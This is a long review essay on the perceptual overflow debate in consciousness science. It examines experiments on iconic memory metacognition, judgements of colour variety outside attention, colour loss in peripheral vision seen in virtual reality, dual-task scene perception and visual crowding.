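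Some researchers treat this sensitivity as a sign of experience. A person who saw a letter clearly has a reason to be confident, but to someone answering from unconscious information, right and wrong guesses should feel alike. If so, and if iconic and fragile memories are unconscious, people should be poor judges of the answers they base on those memories.

In *Accurate Metacognition for Visual Sensory Memory Representations*, Vandenbroucke, Sligte and colleagues (2014) added confidence ratings to a change-detection task. Metacognitive sensitivity was similar for iconic, fragile and working memory, which the researchers took as evidence that people are as conscious of the first two as of the third. Anil Seth, one of the researchers, wrote in the NeuroBanter blog post *Accurate metacognition for visual sensory memory* that the impression of seeing more than we can attend to is not an illusion.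 An earlier version of the paper was titled *Accurate metacognition for unattended visual representations*. But the cue had told people which position mattered before they answered, so they were rating their confidence about an item they had already turned their attention to. Good judgement about that item does not show that they would have judged the others equally well.

Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, therefore removed the spatial cue. They used a registered report, fixing their methods and analyses in advance. A ring of coloured letters appeared for 250 milliseconds. After a further 250 milliseconds, or after eight seconds, one of the letters appeared in the centre, and people clicked where it had been in the ring and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The short delay tested iconic memory and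 the long one working memory. For each delay separately, the ring gained a letter after each correct answer and lost one after each mistake, which kept accuracy close to 50 per cent in both.

The 101 people in the analysis could cope with more letters at the short delay, so iconic memory had the larger capacity (d = 0.32, where d is the difference in standard deviations). This comparison doesn't depend on Cowan's formula, because it uses only the number of letters at which people were wrong half the time. But metacognitive sensitivity was higher for working memory (d = 0.47). After an adjustment for how much the number of letters had varied, the difference was about 0.03 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. The difference was smaller but still present (d = 0.23) in a check that used only trials with the number of letters each person had seen most often.

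The researchers had also expected confidence to be higher at the short delay, which would have been a sign of inflation, the tendency for unattended vision to seem richer than the information it carries. In the preregistered test, confidence was slightly lower at the short delay.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Vandenbroucke and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 24 people had to identify an item instead of detecting a change. According to Comay and colleagues, metacognitive sensitivity in that experiment was also lower for iconic memory than for working memory. The finding of equal sensitivity therefore comes from change detection, where a person might notice that something is different, perhaps from a hint of motion, without having seen what was there before. Identification is closer to the experience of specific details that the overflow argument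 requires.

### Weaker experience or weaker knowledge of it

The 2025 result is compatible with people having experienced the letters at the short delay. Their confidence still tracked their accuracy better than chance, so even if metacognition marks experience, they were conscious of some of what iconic memory contained. Comay and colleagues admit that eight seconds gives people longer to reflect on what they saw, which could improve their judgement even if the original experience was the same, but they answer that the 2014 identification experiment gave the same pattern without relying on a long wait.

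The 2025 experiment may also have put iconic memory at a disadvantage by asking only where a letter had been. Sligte and colleagues note that when people make mistakes in iconic memory tasks, they tend to misplace items rather than report items that were never there. A viewer might have seen an R distinctly and then lost track of its position, so low confidence about the position would be little guide to their experience of the R. People also could not report that they had seen something letter-like in a position without knowing which letter it was.

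People's confidence can also fail to match their memory for other reasons, even when they are deliberately remembering something. *Accuracy and confidence of visual short term memory* describes people who held a striped pattern in mind while a second one sometimes appeared. The second pattern made them less accurate only when its orientation differed enough from the first, but its effect on their confidence did not depend on orientation in the same way.

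A defender of overflow can also argue that rating one's confidence itself uses cognitive access. If people experience more than they access, they may also experience more than they can judge well, and weak metacognition is then no evidence against the experience. Comay and colleagues mention the philosopher Matthias Michel's replies that the same doubt applies to almost every measure of consciousness, and that much of science and ordinary life relies on people judging their own experience fairly well. These replies are reasons not to dismiss confidence ratings altogether, but overflow requires only that people judge some brief and crowded experiences less well.

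However, anyone who discounts the lower sensitivity found in 2025 because metacognition measures only access must also stop treating the equal sensitivity found in 2014 as evidence for rich experience. In both studies, people rated their confidence after learning which item mattered, by which time they had tried to bring it into working memory. Their ratings are direct evidence about that item, but the overflow thesis concerns all the items they were not asked to judge.

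## Colour and detail at the edge of vision

Bronfman, Brezis and colleagues (2014), in *We See More Than We Can Report*, studied the items that a cue does not pick out by asking a single question about all of them at once. The question was about a summary statistic, which is a property of a group, such as average size or variety of colour, that a person may be able to judge without knowing each member. An answer of "high" or "low" takes up little memory, so people might still be able to give it after the colours themselves have faded.

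### Letters in one row, colours in the others

People saw 24 coloured letters, in four rows of six, for 300 milliseconds. Just before the letters appeared, a white rectangle marked one row to show people where to concentrate. About a second after the letters vanished, a small square marked one position in that row, and people named the letter that had been there. They then judged how varied the colours were, either in the cued row or in the other three rows, depending on the block of trials. Each letter's colour came from any of 19 hues around the colour wheel when variety was high, and from six neighbouring hues when it was low. The experimenters stressed that naming the letter was the main task and corrected mistakes only on that task.

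Stazicker takes his case of access without focal attention from the first experiment, where people were 69 per cent accurate for the cued row and 66 per cent accurate for the uncued rows. The scores are less similar than they look, because people could base their answers on 18 letters in the uncued rows but only six in the cued row.

Judging the colours did not reliably impair memory for the letters. The nine people in the second experiment remembered an estimated 2.94 letters when letters were their only task, and 3.08 when they also judged the uncued colours. When the experimenters told them to attend to the colours first, accuracy on the colours rose from 65 to 75 per cent, but the estimate fell to 2.47 letters. Deliberate attention to the colours therefore reduced memory for the letters, but judging the colours did not seem to reduce it when people put the letters first. If people had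 switched between the tasks from trial to trial, they would have done worse on the letters when they did well on the colours, but they did not. However, nine people are too few to rule out a small effect on memory for the letters.

People may have guessed correctly from colours they did not experience. To test this, Bronfman and colleagues provided an escape button for trials on which someone had no impression of the uncued colours. Nobody pressed it when the letters had colours. In the third experiment, ten of the displays had only white letters in the uncued rows, and six of the nine people used the button appropriately, with an average detection rate of 93 per cent. If the other three did not press it when there was no colour to see, their not pressing it on ordinary trials is weak evidence of what they saw.

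The second test made the whole display hard to see. Twelve people saw the letters for only 16.7 milliseconds before patterned masks appeared. They then rated how well they had seen the colours and judged how varied the colours were. When they reported not seeing the colours, their judgements of variety were right 47 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. This rose to 68 per cent when they had partly seen the colours and 84 per cent when they had seen them well. In a further experiment, most of the letters were either red or blue, and people could pick the dominant colour better than chance even when they reported no experience of colour. People seem able to register unconsciously which colour predominates, but not how varied the colours are.

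However, masks weaken the signal, whereas the letters in the main experiment were clear but unattended. An unconscious process might fail with a weak signal and succeed with a clear one. Bronfman and colleagues acknowledge this difference, which is the main gap in their argument.

### From variety to individual colours

In *Rich conscious perception outside focal attention*, Block welcomes the experiment as a way around the old problem that people can report an experience only after it has passed through working memory. He reasons that about three letters from the cued row occupied working memory, yet people could still judge the variety of colours elsewhere, so their visual systems must have told several colours apart. The masking results suggest that unconscious perception of the colours is not enough for this judgement. Block concludes that people experienced specific colours beyond the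 capacity of working memory. He regards the judgement of variety, which they did access, as a trace of experiences they did not access.

Block's argument requires people to experience more than a few of the uncued colours. According to Gross and Flombaum, noticing three would be enough to do the task, because a person could answer "high" whenever two of them were far apart on the colour wheel. In the first experiment, two would be enough. Two hues drawn at random from the full 19, as in the high-variety displays, are more than five steps apart 42 per cent of the time, while two from the six neighbouring hues in a low-variety display never are. Someone who saw two of the colours perfectly, and answered "high" only when they were more than five steps apart, would be right on 42 per cent of the high-variety displays and all of the low-variety ones. The average is 71 per cent, which is better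 than people actually did.

Bronfman, Jacobson and Usher (2019), in *Impoverished or rich consciousness outside attentional focus*, reply that these viewers would have needed more colours than this, because nobody sees unattended colours perfectly and nobody had told them where the boundary between high and low lay. They add that even three colours would be a thin version of overflow. It would be very thin, though, since three letters and three colours are only slightly more than the usual estimate of four items, whereas Sperling's viewers seemed to have nine letters.

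### Variety without the colours

Another reply is that people experience the variety but not the colours themselves. Ward, Bear and Scholl (2016), in *Can you perceive ensembles without perceiving individuals?*, repeated the task but shuffled the colours in the uncued rows a tenth of a second after the letters appeared. The variety stayed the same, and people still judged it accurately, but they did not notice that the letters had changed colour. Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher defended the same view in *What Is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?* (2016), arguing that outside the focus of attention people experience a summary of the scene but not the individual items.

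To see what such a summary requires, suppose that hues are numbers on a straight scale rather than positions on a colour wheel. One row of four letters has the hues 80, 110, 90 and 100, and another has 20, 170, 70 and 120. Both rows average 95. The average squared distance from that mean, a standard measure of spread, is 125 for the first row and 3,125 for the second.

| What the visual system keeps | Similar row | Varied row | Can it judge variety? |
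|---|---|---|---|
| Every hue | Spread of 125 | Spread of 3,125 | Yes |
| Only the average hue | 95 | 95 | No |
| The sum of the hues and the sum of their squares | 380 and 36,600 | 380 and 48,600 | Yes |
| Each pair of neighbours blended into one hue | 95 and 95 | 95 and 95 | No |
| Every hue, with a typical error of 60 | Spread of about 2,825 | Spread of about 5,825 | Poorly |

The two sums are enough because the spread equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average. For the similar row, this is 36,600 ÷ 4 − 95², or 125. A system could add each hue to one running total and its square to another, and so register the variety without storing any particular colour. Rearranging the colours would not alter either total, so a viewer with only the totals would miss the changes Ward and colleagues introduced.

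But each hue has to be fairly accurate when it enters the totals. If neighbouring letters blend first, the two rows become identical. If each hue is off by about 60 degrees on the colour wheel, the errors add some 2,700 to both spreads on average. The varied row then has only about twice the spread of the similar one, instead of 25 times, and on any one trial the similar row may easily have the larger spread. Such errors affect the average much less because they tend to cancel out. Computer simulations by Bronfman and colleagues show the same pattern. With errors of 60 degrees, a simulated system could identify which half of the wheel a single colour came from about 70 per cent of the time, and was over 95 per cent accurate about the average of 18 colours. To judge variety as well as people did, it needed errors smaller than about 40 degrees.

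People can judge the variety of colours well only if their visual system distinguishes individual colours at some stage. Vision outside attention therefore can't be a uniform blur. This doesn't settle whether people experience those colours, because the visual system would calculate their variety in the same way whether or not they did.

Usher, Bronfman and colleagues (2018), in *Consciousness without report*, tried to close this gap. They found that when viewing conditions were poor, people could tell whether items were the same or different only if they could also identify them. They infer that people base judgements of variety on a brief experience of the items themselves. This is good evidence against a mechanism that detects difference without distinguishing the colours. But critics can reply that the visual system distinguishes the colours unconsciously, in which case people would also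 fail at both tasks when the signal was too weak. Poor viewing conditions, like the masks, also limit the signal rather than attention.

Bronfman, Jacobson and Usher also ask what it would be like to see a variety of colour without seeing any colours. Viewers see the letters as differing specifically in colour, which is hard to imagine without at least some reds or greens in the experience. Bronfman and colleagues suggest that people may see the colours without seeing which letter has which. This would explain why nobody noticed the colours changing places. If it is right, people should notice when the reds and greens change to blues and yellows, even if the variety stays the same. That result would count against the pure summary view, because a measure of variety alone would not register the change.

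### Letters further from the centre of gaze

All these letters were fairly close to the centre of gaze, and the uncued rows were next to the cued one. In *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022) arranged the 24 letters in a large circle about 21 degrees from where people looked. One degree is roughly the width of a centimetre at arm's length. A cue marked one quarter of the circle, and people again named a letter from that quarter and judged how varied the colours were there or in the rest of the circle.

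This time people judged the uncued colours less accurately, at 66.3 per cent against 74.4 for the cued quarter. They also named slightly fewer letters correctly when judging the uncued colours, 47.0 per cent against 50.5. Tiredness may explain some of that drop, because everyone judged the uncued colours in the second half of the session. Jackson-Nielsen, Cohen and Pitts (2017) also found that people did worse when they judged summary statistics alongside another task, and concluded that conscious perception of these statistics needs some attention. So people can judge the colours of letters they are not focusing on, but the diffuse attention left over from the main task probably helps.

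Hawkins and colleagues also asked people to rate how well they had seen the individual colours. A rating of 2 out of 4 meant a vague sense that the letters had colours, without a clear perception of individual ones. The average rating was 1.99 for the uncued letters, as the summary view would predict, but only 2.18 for the cued letters, which people were attending to. If ratings this low rule out experience of individual colours, they also rule it out for many of the attended letters.

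### Grey surroundings that people do not notice

Outside the laboratory, people have longer than a third of a second to look. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) gave 160 people virtual-reality headsets and let them look around filmed scenes, such as an orchestra rehearsal or a street dance, with no task. Each person explored five scenes for 20 seconds each. The last scene began in full colour. After seven seconds, the colour began to fade everywhere except in a circle around the point where the person was looking. Five seconds later, everything outside the circle was grey, and it stayed grey for the remaining eight seconds. An eye tracker moved the circle with the person's gaze, so there was colour wherever they looked.

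Four groups of 40 people had circles of different sizes.

| Radius of the coloured circle | Share who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

The smallest circle of colour covers less than 5 per cent of the ordinary visual field, yet almost a third of the people shown it did not notice that everything outside it was grey.

The experimenters questioned people as soon as the scene ended, finishing with a targeted question about the change, then put them back in the scene and pointed out the effect. They counted people as unaware only if they had missed the change even on the last question and later confirmed that they had not noticed it the first time. Everyone could see the grey clearly the second time, so the eye's limited colour vision away from the centre did not explain why people had missed it. In a second experiment, 20 people watched for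 the loss of colour and pressed a button when they saw it. They detected it half the time when the colour ended about 37.5 degrees from the centre of gaze, so attention helped a great deal.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that our sense of a colourful visual world is largely incorrect, but defenders of rich experience do not have to accept this. *An embarrassment of richnesses* argues that failing to notice the loss of colour does not entail that the experience had no colour. Someone whose attention is too narrow to notice the scene turning grey may also fail to notice their own experience turning grey. The colour also faded slowly, so no sudden change drew attention outwards.

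This reply is coherent, but it weakens Block's argument from the letter displays. It implies that people's experience lost most of its colour for several seconds and that many of them did not notice. His argument assumes that we should believe people who say they saw nearly all the letters. If people can be so wrong about the colour of most of their visual field, their reports about unattended letters are less reliable.

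The result is also a problem for the sparse view, because 70 per cent of people noticed when the circle was smallest. So colour more than 10 degrees from the centre of gaze affected what most people were aware of, even though they had no reason to look for it. The visual system also uses colour whose absence people may not notice. *Color needs luminance for visual selection during scene search* describes earlier experiments in which removing colour away from the centre of gaze affected eye movements and how long people took to find things.

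### Inflation

According to the inflation hypothesis, unattended vision seems to have more colour and detail than it does because people overrate it. The hypothesis grew out of work by Dobromir Rahnev, Hakwan Lau and colleagues, who in 2011 compared how people detect faint patterns in attended and unattended places. They strengthened the unattended patterns until sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell "pattern" from "no pattern", was the same in both places. But people had a more lenient criterion for the unattended place, so they were readier to say that a pattern was there.

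Rahnev and colleagues explained this by supposing that attention makes the brain's responses steadier and that people apply the same criterion to both places. For example, a person might say "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds 1.5. In the attended place, the evidence averages 0 without a pattern and 2 with one, with a standard deviation of 1. In the unattended place, it averages 0 and 3, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Dividing the difference between the averages by the standard deviation gives a d′ of 2 in both places. But if the evidence is normally distributed, the person will say "yes" to 69 per cent of attended patterns and 84 per cent of unattended ones. When there is no pattern, they will wrongly say "yes" 7 per cent of the time in the attended place and 16 per cent of the time in the unattended one, because the noisier evidence exceeds the criterion more often.

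In *Subjective Inflation*, J. D. Knotts, Brian Odegaard, Lau and David Rosenthal argue that this bias can explain why vision seems rich without any overflow. The hypothesis could also explain why people do not notice the missing colour in virtual reality, since someone who needs little evidence to judge that colour is present will not easily conclude that it has gone.

A lenient criterion is hard to interpret, however. It might mean that people have a vivid impression of a pattern that is not there, or only that they are more willing to say "yes" when unsure. In the first case, unattended experience is rich, although much of its content is wrong, while in the second it may be no more detailed than the information people take in without attention.

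Inflation does not appear everywhere. Hawkins and colleagues, who include Odegaard, repeated their experiment with confidence ratings. People were appropriately less confident about the uncued colours, averaging 2.58 out of 4 against 2.94 for the cued ones. Confidence tracked accuracy at 0.90 of the level each person's sensitivity would allow for the uncued colours and 0.80 for the cued ones, a difference that was not statistically reliable. People therefore knew when they had misjudged the unattended colours about as well as could be expected. Comay and colleagues found no excess of confidence in iconic memory either. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports that people who miss unexpected objects tend to err in the opposite direction, denying that they saw things about which they have some information. Inflation may be confined to simple patterns that people are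 expecting.

### Colour supplied by the brain

In filling-in, unlike inflation, the brain generates colour or detail that the eyes have not supplied, and the person experiences the result. Marte Otten and colleagues found an illusion in which this happens across a large part of the visual field. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Illusion Reveals that the Brain Fills in Peripheral Vision*, reports that the effect seems to hold for many basic visual features. If filling-in explains why everyday scenes look colourful, people experience colour outside focal attention, but the brain generates some of that colour and may get it wrong.

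Memory may be one source of the colour people see at the edge of vision. Metzger, Valsecchi and Toscani (2026), in *Enhanced memory colour in peripheral vision*, asked people to adjust pictures of familiar objects until they looked grey. People tend to overshoot in this task. For example, they tint a banana towards blue because it may still look slightly yellow when it is physically grey. They overshot more when the object was 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, where the eyes give poorer information about colour and memory seems to count for more.

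Memory does not seem to hide the loss of colour from a whole scene, though. Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, had 12 people study scenes in virtual reality. Later, each person turned their head towards a view from one of these scenes that was grey beyond a central circle of colour. Two of the six people who had just seen the adjacent part of the scene noticed the missing colour. None of the other six, who had seen a plain grey image, did. If memory filled in the colour, the first group should have been less likely to notice. Zivsak and colleagues suggest instead that people use memory to form expectations, so they notice when the expected colour is absent.

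With groups of six, 33 per cent is only two people. If exactly two of the 12 were going to notice regardless of what they had seen first, both would end up in the same group by chance 45 per cent of the time. A study by Cohen, described in Nautilus, makes the result more credible, because people in it could spot smaller changes in familiar images than in unfamiliar ones. That finding also counts against the idea that memory covers up what is missing.

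Cohen has also suggested, with Jordan Rubenstein, that the colour comes from earlier glances. People move their eyes several times a second, so most of a scene has recently been near the centre of gaze. Discover reports that Cohen and Rubenstein propose that the brain combines these glances into an experience of colour across the whole scene. This would explain why people in the virtual-reality experiment went on seeing colour, but only if the brain kept the colour from earlier glances and ignored the grey now reaching the eyes.

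### How much a glance gives

Another explanation for the gap between what people seem to see and what they report is that experimenters ask for too little. Andrew Haun, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues argued in *Are we underestimating the richness of visual experience?* (2017) that standard experiments allow only a few answers, and that researchers then mistake this limit for a limit on experience. Someone who presses a button for "red" may also have seen the exact shade, the shape of the patch, its texture and what was around it. Letting people describe a scene in their own words removes the restriction, but they may still not think to mention everything they saw.

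Qianchen, Gallagher and Tsuchiya (2022), in *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance*, asked people many specific questions about what they had seen. Fifteen people each saw 80 photographs for 133 milliseconds, followed by scrambled images that masked them. After each photograph they saw 20 or 21 small patches, one at a time, and said whether each had been part of it and how sure they were. Most of the patches came from unrelated photographs. In a second experiment, 240 people did the task online with six patches per photograph. People distinguished the patches they had seen from unrelated ones with more than 80 per cent accuracy. They recognised fewer patches from the edges of the photograph, but were just as good at rejecting patches that had not been in it.

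A general impression of the scene could account for part of this success, since someone who has glimpsed a beach can rule out a patch of kitchen wall. To test for finer detail, the researchers included patches in which one object had replaced another. For example, a girl wearing headphones in the photograph might be wearing doughnuts in the patch. People evidently took in more than the gist, though how well they could tell the original object from its replacement depended on the object's size and whether it suited the scene.

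Tsuchiya's team takes no side on overflow, and these results don't favour it over rival accounts. Each photograph and its patches took about 45 seconds, so people were still answering correctly long after iconic and fragile memory would have faded. They must have used a durable memory that was available for report. If standard experiments underestimate what people experience in a glance, they also underestimate what people can access afterwards, so the difference between the two may be no larger than previously thought.

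## Scenes and crowded objects seen while attention is occupied

In Tsuchiya's photograph experiments, people only had to look at the picture during the flash. Psychologists use the dual-task method to find out what people take in while concentrating on something else. Participants do a demanding task at the centre of a screen while judging something that appears briefly at the side. They also do each task alone. If neither score is lower when they do both at once, the side task presumably needs little of the attention that the central task takes up.

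### Animals beside a ring of letters

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Li, VanRullen and colleagues (2002), in *Rapid natural scene categorization in the near absence of attention*, showed people five randomly rotated letters, each a T or an L, and asked whether all five were the same or one was different. F's replaced the letters after 133 to 240 milliseconds, depending on the person. Shortly after the letters appeared, a colour photograph flashed for 27 milliseconds about six degrees from the centre, followed by a masking pattern. People released a mouse button if the photograph contained an animal.

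People averaged 77 per cent on the letters alone and 76 per cent on the animals alone. When they did both tasks together, none of the five participants did reliably worse on either. They did equally well when they had to spot vehicles and reject animals, so they were not just noticing that something stood in the foreground.

Li and colleagues then replaced the photograph with simpler images, asking people to tell a T from an L, or a disc with red on its right half from one with red on its left. People scored 74 per cent on the first task and 78 per cent on the second when they did each alone. When they also had to judge the central letters, they scored 51 per cent on both, where guessing gives 50. So the central task did take up attention that some tasks need. People also did not seem to be switching quickly from the photograph to the central letters. Taking 66 milliseconds off the time for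 those letters cut the score on them to 66 per cent, and switching would have taken at least that long.

Two of the five participants were also authors, and everyone practised for more than ten hours. Practice is unlikely to explain the result, since the test photographs were new and the same amount of practice did not help with the discs. But the evidence supports a small effect of the second task more securely than no effect at all. People took 117 milliseconds longer to respond to the animals when they also had to judge the letters. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to competition between the two responses, though they note that attention also speeds up perception. A later dual-task study, *Object detection in natural scenes*, found that people detected animals and vehicles less well when they also had a central task, but the impairment was much smaller than for coloured discs.

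### Distinct processes

Koch and Tsuchiya (2007), in *Attention and consciousness*, used these results to argue that attention and consciousness are distinct brain processes. They meant top-down attention, which a person directs for some purpose, rather than bottom-up attention, which a flash or a sudden movement attracts.

They argued that attention and consciousness can each occur without the other. For attention without consciousness, they cited pictures of nudes that attracted people's attention even when a flashing pattern kept them from seeing the pictures. They also cited a patient with blindsight who responded faster to targets in his blind field when a cue drew his attention there. For consciousness with hardly any attention, they cited the animal experiment and how easily people get the gist of a scene, for example that it shows a beach.

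The first half of this argument has little bearing on whether experience needs attention, because two processes can be distinct even though one depends on the other, as digestion depends on eating. The second half bears on it only if people experienced the photographs, and Li and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the answers. Koch and Tsuchiya say that people in such experiments are confident and do see the things at the side, though often indistinctly. But they also say that the brain begins to sort pictures with animals from others within about 120 milliseconds, and that people often respond at this speed without having consciously seen the picture. Accurate answers alone could therefore come from unconscious sorting, so the case for experience rests on what people say about the photographs.

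People also reported the animals by releasing the button, so if they experienced the animals, they had access to them. These results could therefore support experience without focal attention, but not overflow.

### Harder tasks

Cohen, Alvarez and Nakayama (2011), in *Natural-Scene Perception Requires Attention*, suspected that the letter task had left people with spare attention. They gave people tasks that required continuous effort, such as following moving discs or picking out numbers in a stream of characters. On the last trial, a scene appeared in the background without warning, and some people did not notice it. In other experiments, people had to judge the scene while doing the central task, and their judgments got worse only when the central task was hard enough. According to *New Research From Psychological Science*, a digest from the journal's publisher, APS, people perceived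 the scene less well as the task got harder.

The dual-task result is the more useful of the two because people in those experiments knew they would have to judge the scene and still did worse. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that asking people whether they noticed an unexpected scene is a problematic way to find out whether they saw it. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* found something similar when people had to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. A more demanding concurrent task changed their accuracy, and their awareness of the scenes was more a matter of degree under high load.

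Load theory, which holds that all perception draws on a limited capacity, can explain both sets of results. *Blinded by the load* suggests that the brain is already primed for the gist of scenes and for biologically important things such as faces, so they need less attention than letters to reach awareness. People would then still perceive them during a moderately hard task, but less well during a harder one. But a harder task may interfere with something other than perception. *Demystifying visual awareness* proposes treating the two tasks as a single complex one, which people may fail because they can only make decisions of limited complexity. It still concludes that every task seems to require some attention.

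### What "near absence" can establish

Cohen, Cavanagh and colleagues (2012), in *The attentional requirements of consciousness*, held that attention is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. In a reply, *Top-down attention and consciousness*, Tsuchiya, Block and Koch read them as assuming that if any one of four ways of withdrawing attention removes conscious perception, consciousness requires attention. They objected that none of the four withdraws attention without changing something else. They also argued that if people are conscious of something without attention under some conditions, attention is not necessary for consciousness, even if they lose consciousness of it under others.

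This second point is logically right, but it requires a case with no attention at all, and Tsuchiya and colleagues admit in their reply that nobody has one. They say they had claimed consciousness only in the "near absence" of top-down attention, because behavioural experiments cannot exclude diffuse attention to the peripheral stimulus. They also doubt that bottom-up attention can be separated from consciousness, since a stronger stimulus attracts more bottom-up attention.

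Suppose that spotting an animal takes a tenth as much attention as judging a disc. The central letter task might then leave enough attention for the animal but not for the disc, and following moving objects might leave too little for either. This would explain all the results so far, but so would a visual system that needs no attention to recognise animals, if the harder tasks interfered with people's decisions or memories. The dual-task experiments are good evidence that people can recognise some familiar things without focusing on them, but they can't show that people would still do so with no attention at all.

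Tsuchiya and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to think that some experience needs no top-down attention. In their view, attention settles competition between objects, so it isn't needed when someone sees a single bar on an empty screen. This is plausible for the bar, but less so for an animal in undergrowth. They hoped that researchers would soon test the idea in animals by briefly switching off feedback from higher brain areas to the visual cortex and seeing whether the animals still responded sensibly to what was in front of them. However, in 2007 Koch and Tsuchiya had imagined much the same experiment on a monkey, and they expected the monkey to still perform a well-practised discrimination, but without conscious perception. A successful response would therefore not show that the animal experienced anything.

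In *Is Attention Both Necessary and Sufficient for Consciousness?*, Kaldas (2019) finds that consciousness without attention is much harder to establish than attention without consciousness, because people have to attend to an experience to report it.

### Letters too close together to single out

In *The Grain of Vision and the Grain of Attention*, Block (2013) tried to avoid the question of how much attention is left over. He looked for objects that people can see but cannot single out with attention, however hard they try.

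Block's cases come from crowding, which affects things seen away from the centre of gaze. In a typical example, a person looks at a small cross with three letters set close together some way to its right. The person can tell that there are letters there but, if the three are different, cannot identify the middle one, because its strokes seem to mix with those of its neighbours. The usual explanation is that the visual system gathers features over areas of a certain minimum size and cannot assign the features within an area to the right objects. If all three letters are A's, a case Block calls identity-crowding, mixing their strokes does no harm, and the person can tell that the middle letter is an A.

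A second display has a row of thin upright lines about seven degrees from where the viewer is looking. The viewer can see that the lines are upright, roughly how many there are, and even the white gaps between them, but cannot count the lines because they cannot move their attention from one to the next. Cavanagh had found the same limit with gratings at the centre of gaze. The limit gets worse further out, and by Block's figures attention is 20 times coarser than vision at 15 degrees.

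Block argues that people consciously see the middle A. They can tell that it is there, distinguish it from the background and from other letters, and identify it. They can also wonder "What is that?" about that letter in particular, which some philosophers treat as a test of whether someone sees an object. If they see it but attention cannot select it, people can see an object without attending to it.

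Block's conclusion concerns only attention that selects a single object, and he allows that people may attend diffusely to the area around the letters. He also assumes that objects do not receive object attention when they are too closely spaced for attention to move from one to the next. He suggests testing this assumption directly by checking whether attention to one end of a line spreads along it, but he knew of nobody who had tried. People can also say that the letter is an A, so they have access to what it is.

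### Objects or a texture

Cavanagh draws a different conclusion from these measurements. He thinks people see closely packed items only as a texture. People can attend to the texture, so in his view they attend to everything they see. Block replies that a texture might look letter-like, but it is hard to explain how it could look like A's in particular unless people saw A's. He adds that someone can see a pattern and the objects in it at the same time.

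His experimental evidence is less decisive than it looks. Yury Petrov and Ariella Popple showed people three small tilted gratings away from the centre of gaze and asked which of eight sequences they had seen. People were right 96 per cent of the time when all three leaned right (/ / /), but only 53 per cent when the middle one leaned left (/ \ /). A person who sensed only that everything leaned right could pick the first sequence, because no other option fits. A person who sensed only two rightward tilts and one leftward tilt would have to guess among three sequences. People did better than the one in three expected from guessing, so they evidently knew something about position, but the texture view predicts a drop of this kind.

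Richards (2013), in *Identity-Crowding and Object-Seeing*, accepts for the sake of argument that attention cannot select the middle of the three A's, and denies that people consciously see it. On his account, they experience a jumbled texture while their visual systems register the letters unconsciously. Because the letters are all alike, this unconscious information leads people to the right judgement, and they may mistake the feeling of making that judgement for seeing the letter. When Richards informally showed the three A's to people unfamiliar with the debate, they said that there were "a bunch of 'A's" but that they couldn't really see the centre one.

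Richards also argues that people see an object only if they can pick it out from the others. Block points to the white gaps between the lines as evidence that people see the lines separately, but people cannot count the gaps either. If vision could single out one line, Richards says, people should be able to point to it in thought, and that would amount to attending to it. Block thinks this assumes what is in dispute, because requiring people to be able to point to an object in thought rules out seeing without attention by definition.

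Henry Taylor, who also replied to Block in 2013, and the vision scientist Sayim later defended a related view in *Crowding, Attention and Consciousness*. They argue that inference explains identity-crowding better than conscious perception of the crowded object does. In a simple version of this view, people see the outer A's and conclude that the middle letter is probably also an A. Block had anticipated this version. In Petrov and Popple's experiment, success depended partly on whether the gratings leaned left or right, and he saw no reason why that should affect an inference from the outer gratings. This is a fair reply to the simple version, but it does not answer Richards, because unconscious perception could favour one direction just as conscious perception could.

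In *Seeing and Windows of Integration*, Block responds to both critics by stressing how much of ordinary vision is peripheral. The area of sharpest vision is about two degrees across, a little wider than a thumbnail at arm's length. When someone looks at their outstretched hand, most of it lies outside that area. Crowding is therefore normal in everyday vision, and if Richards is right, people see fewer separate objects at any moment than they suppose.

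Both sides rely on how the displays look. *The Defective Armchair*, Block's later reply to Michael Tye, objects to appeals to what is "intuitively obvious" and accepts people's judgements about their own perception only when experiments support them. Block's own case is incomplete by that standard, because the experiments show that people can identify the middle item but don't show that they experience it as a separate thing.

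Another, simpler reply to Block is that people do see the middle A, but they may be attending to the whole row as one object. Block himself says that attention to an object spreads to its parts, so the middle A would receive some attention as part of the row, even though nobody could attend to it alone.

### Features before objects

Josh Myers uses feature integration theory to argue that attention is necessary for consciousness. The theory, which Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed in 1980, holds that vision registers simple features such as colour and tilt across the whole scene at once, and that selective attention then binds the features at a location into an object. According to *Visual attention in crisis*, the theory also makes attention necessary for seeing details and for most object recognition.

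One kind of evidence for feature integration theory is that people misassign features. When they see coloured letters briefly and cannot focus on any of them, they may report one letter in the colour of another. Some people with brain damage make the same mistakes in ordinary viewing. The theory also fits the finding that people spot a Q among O's quickly, because they need only notice a tail, but take longer to find an O among Q's, because they have to work out which circle lacks one.

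Myers applies this to Sperling's letters. On his account, people experience unbound features all over the display before the tone, which gives them a sense of the whole scene. After the tone, attention binds the features in one row into particular letters. Like Kouider, he thinks people mistake the fragments in the other rows for letters because they expect letters. He explains Bronfman's results similarly, since people can judge how varied the colours are without binding them to letters.

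This fits part of the dual-task evidence very well. A T and an L consist of the same two strokes, and both discs are half red and half green, so people can tell each pair apart only by how the parts are arranged. Li's volunteers were reduced to guessing on these tasks. Their success with animals is harder to explain with the theory, because an animal is a complicated object. Perhaps people recognise animals from separate features, such as fur or an eye, without combining them into a whole. Karla Evans and Treisman found that people whose attention was divided were good at detecting a target in a scene but considerably worse at identifying it, as we would expect if they had only the features.

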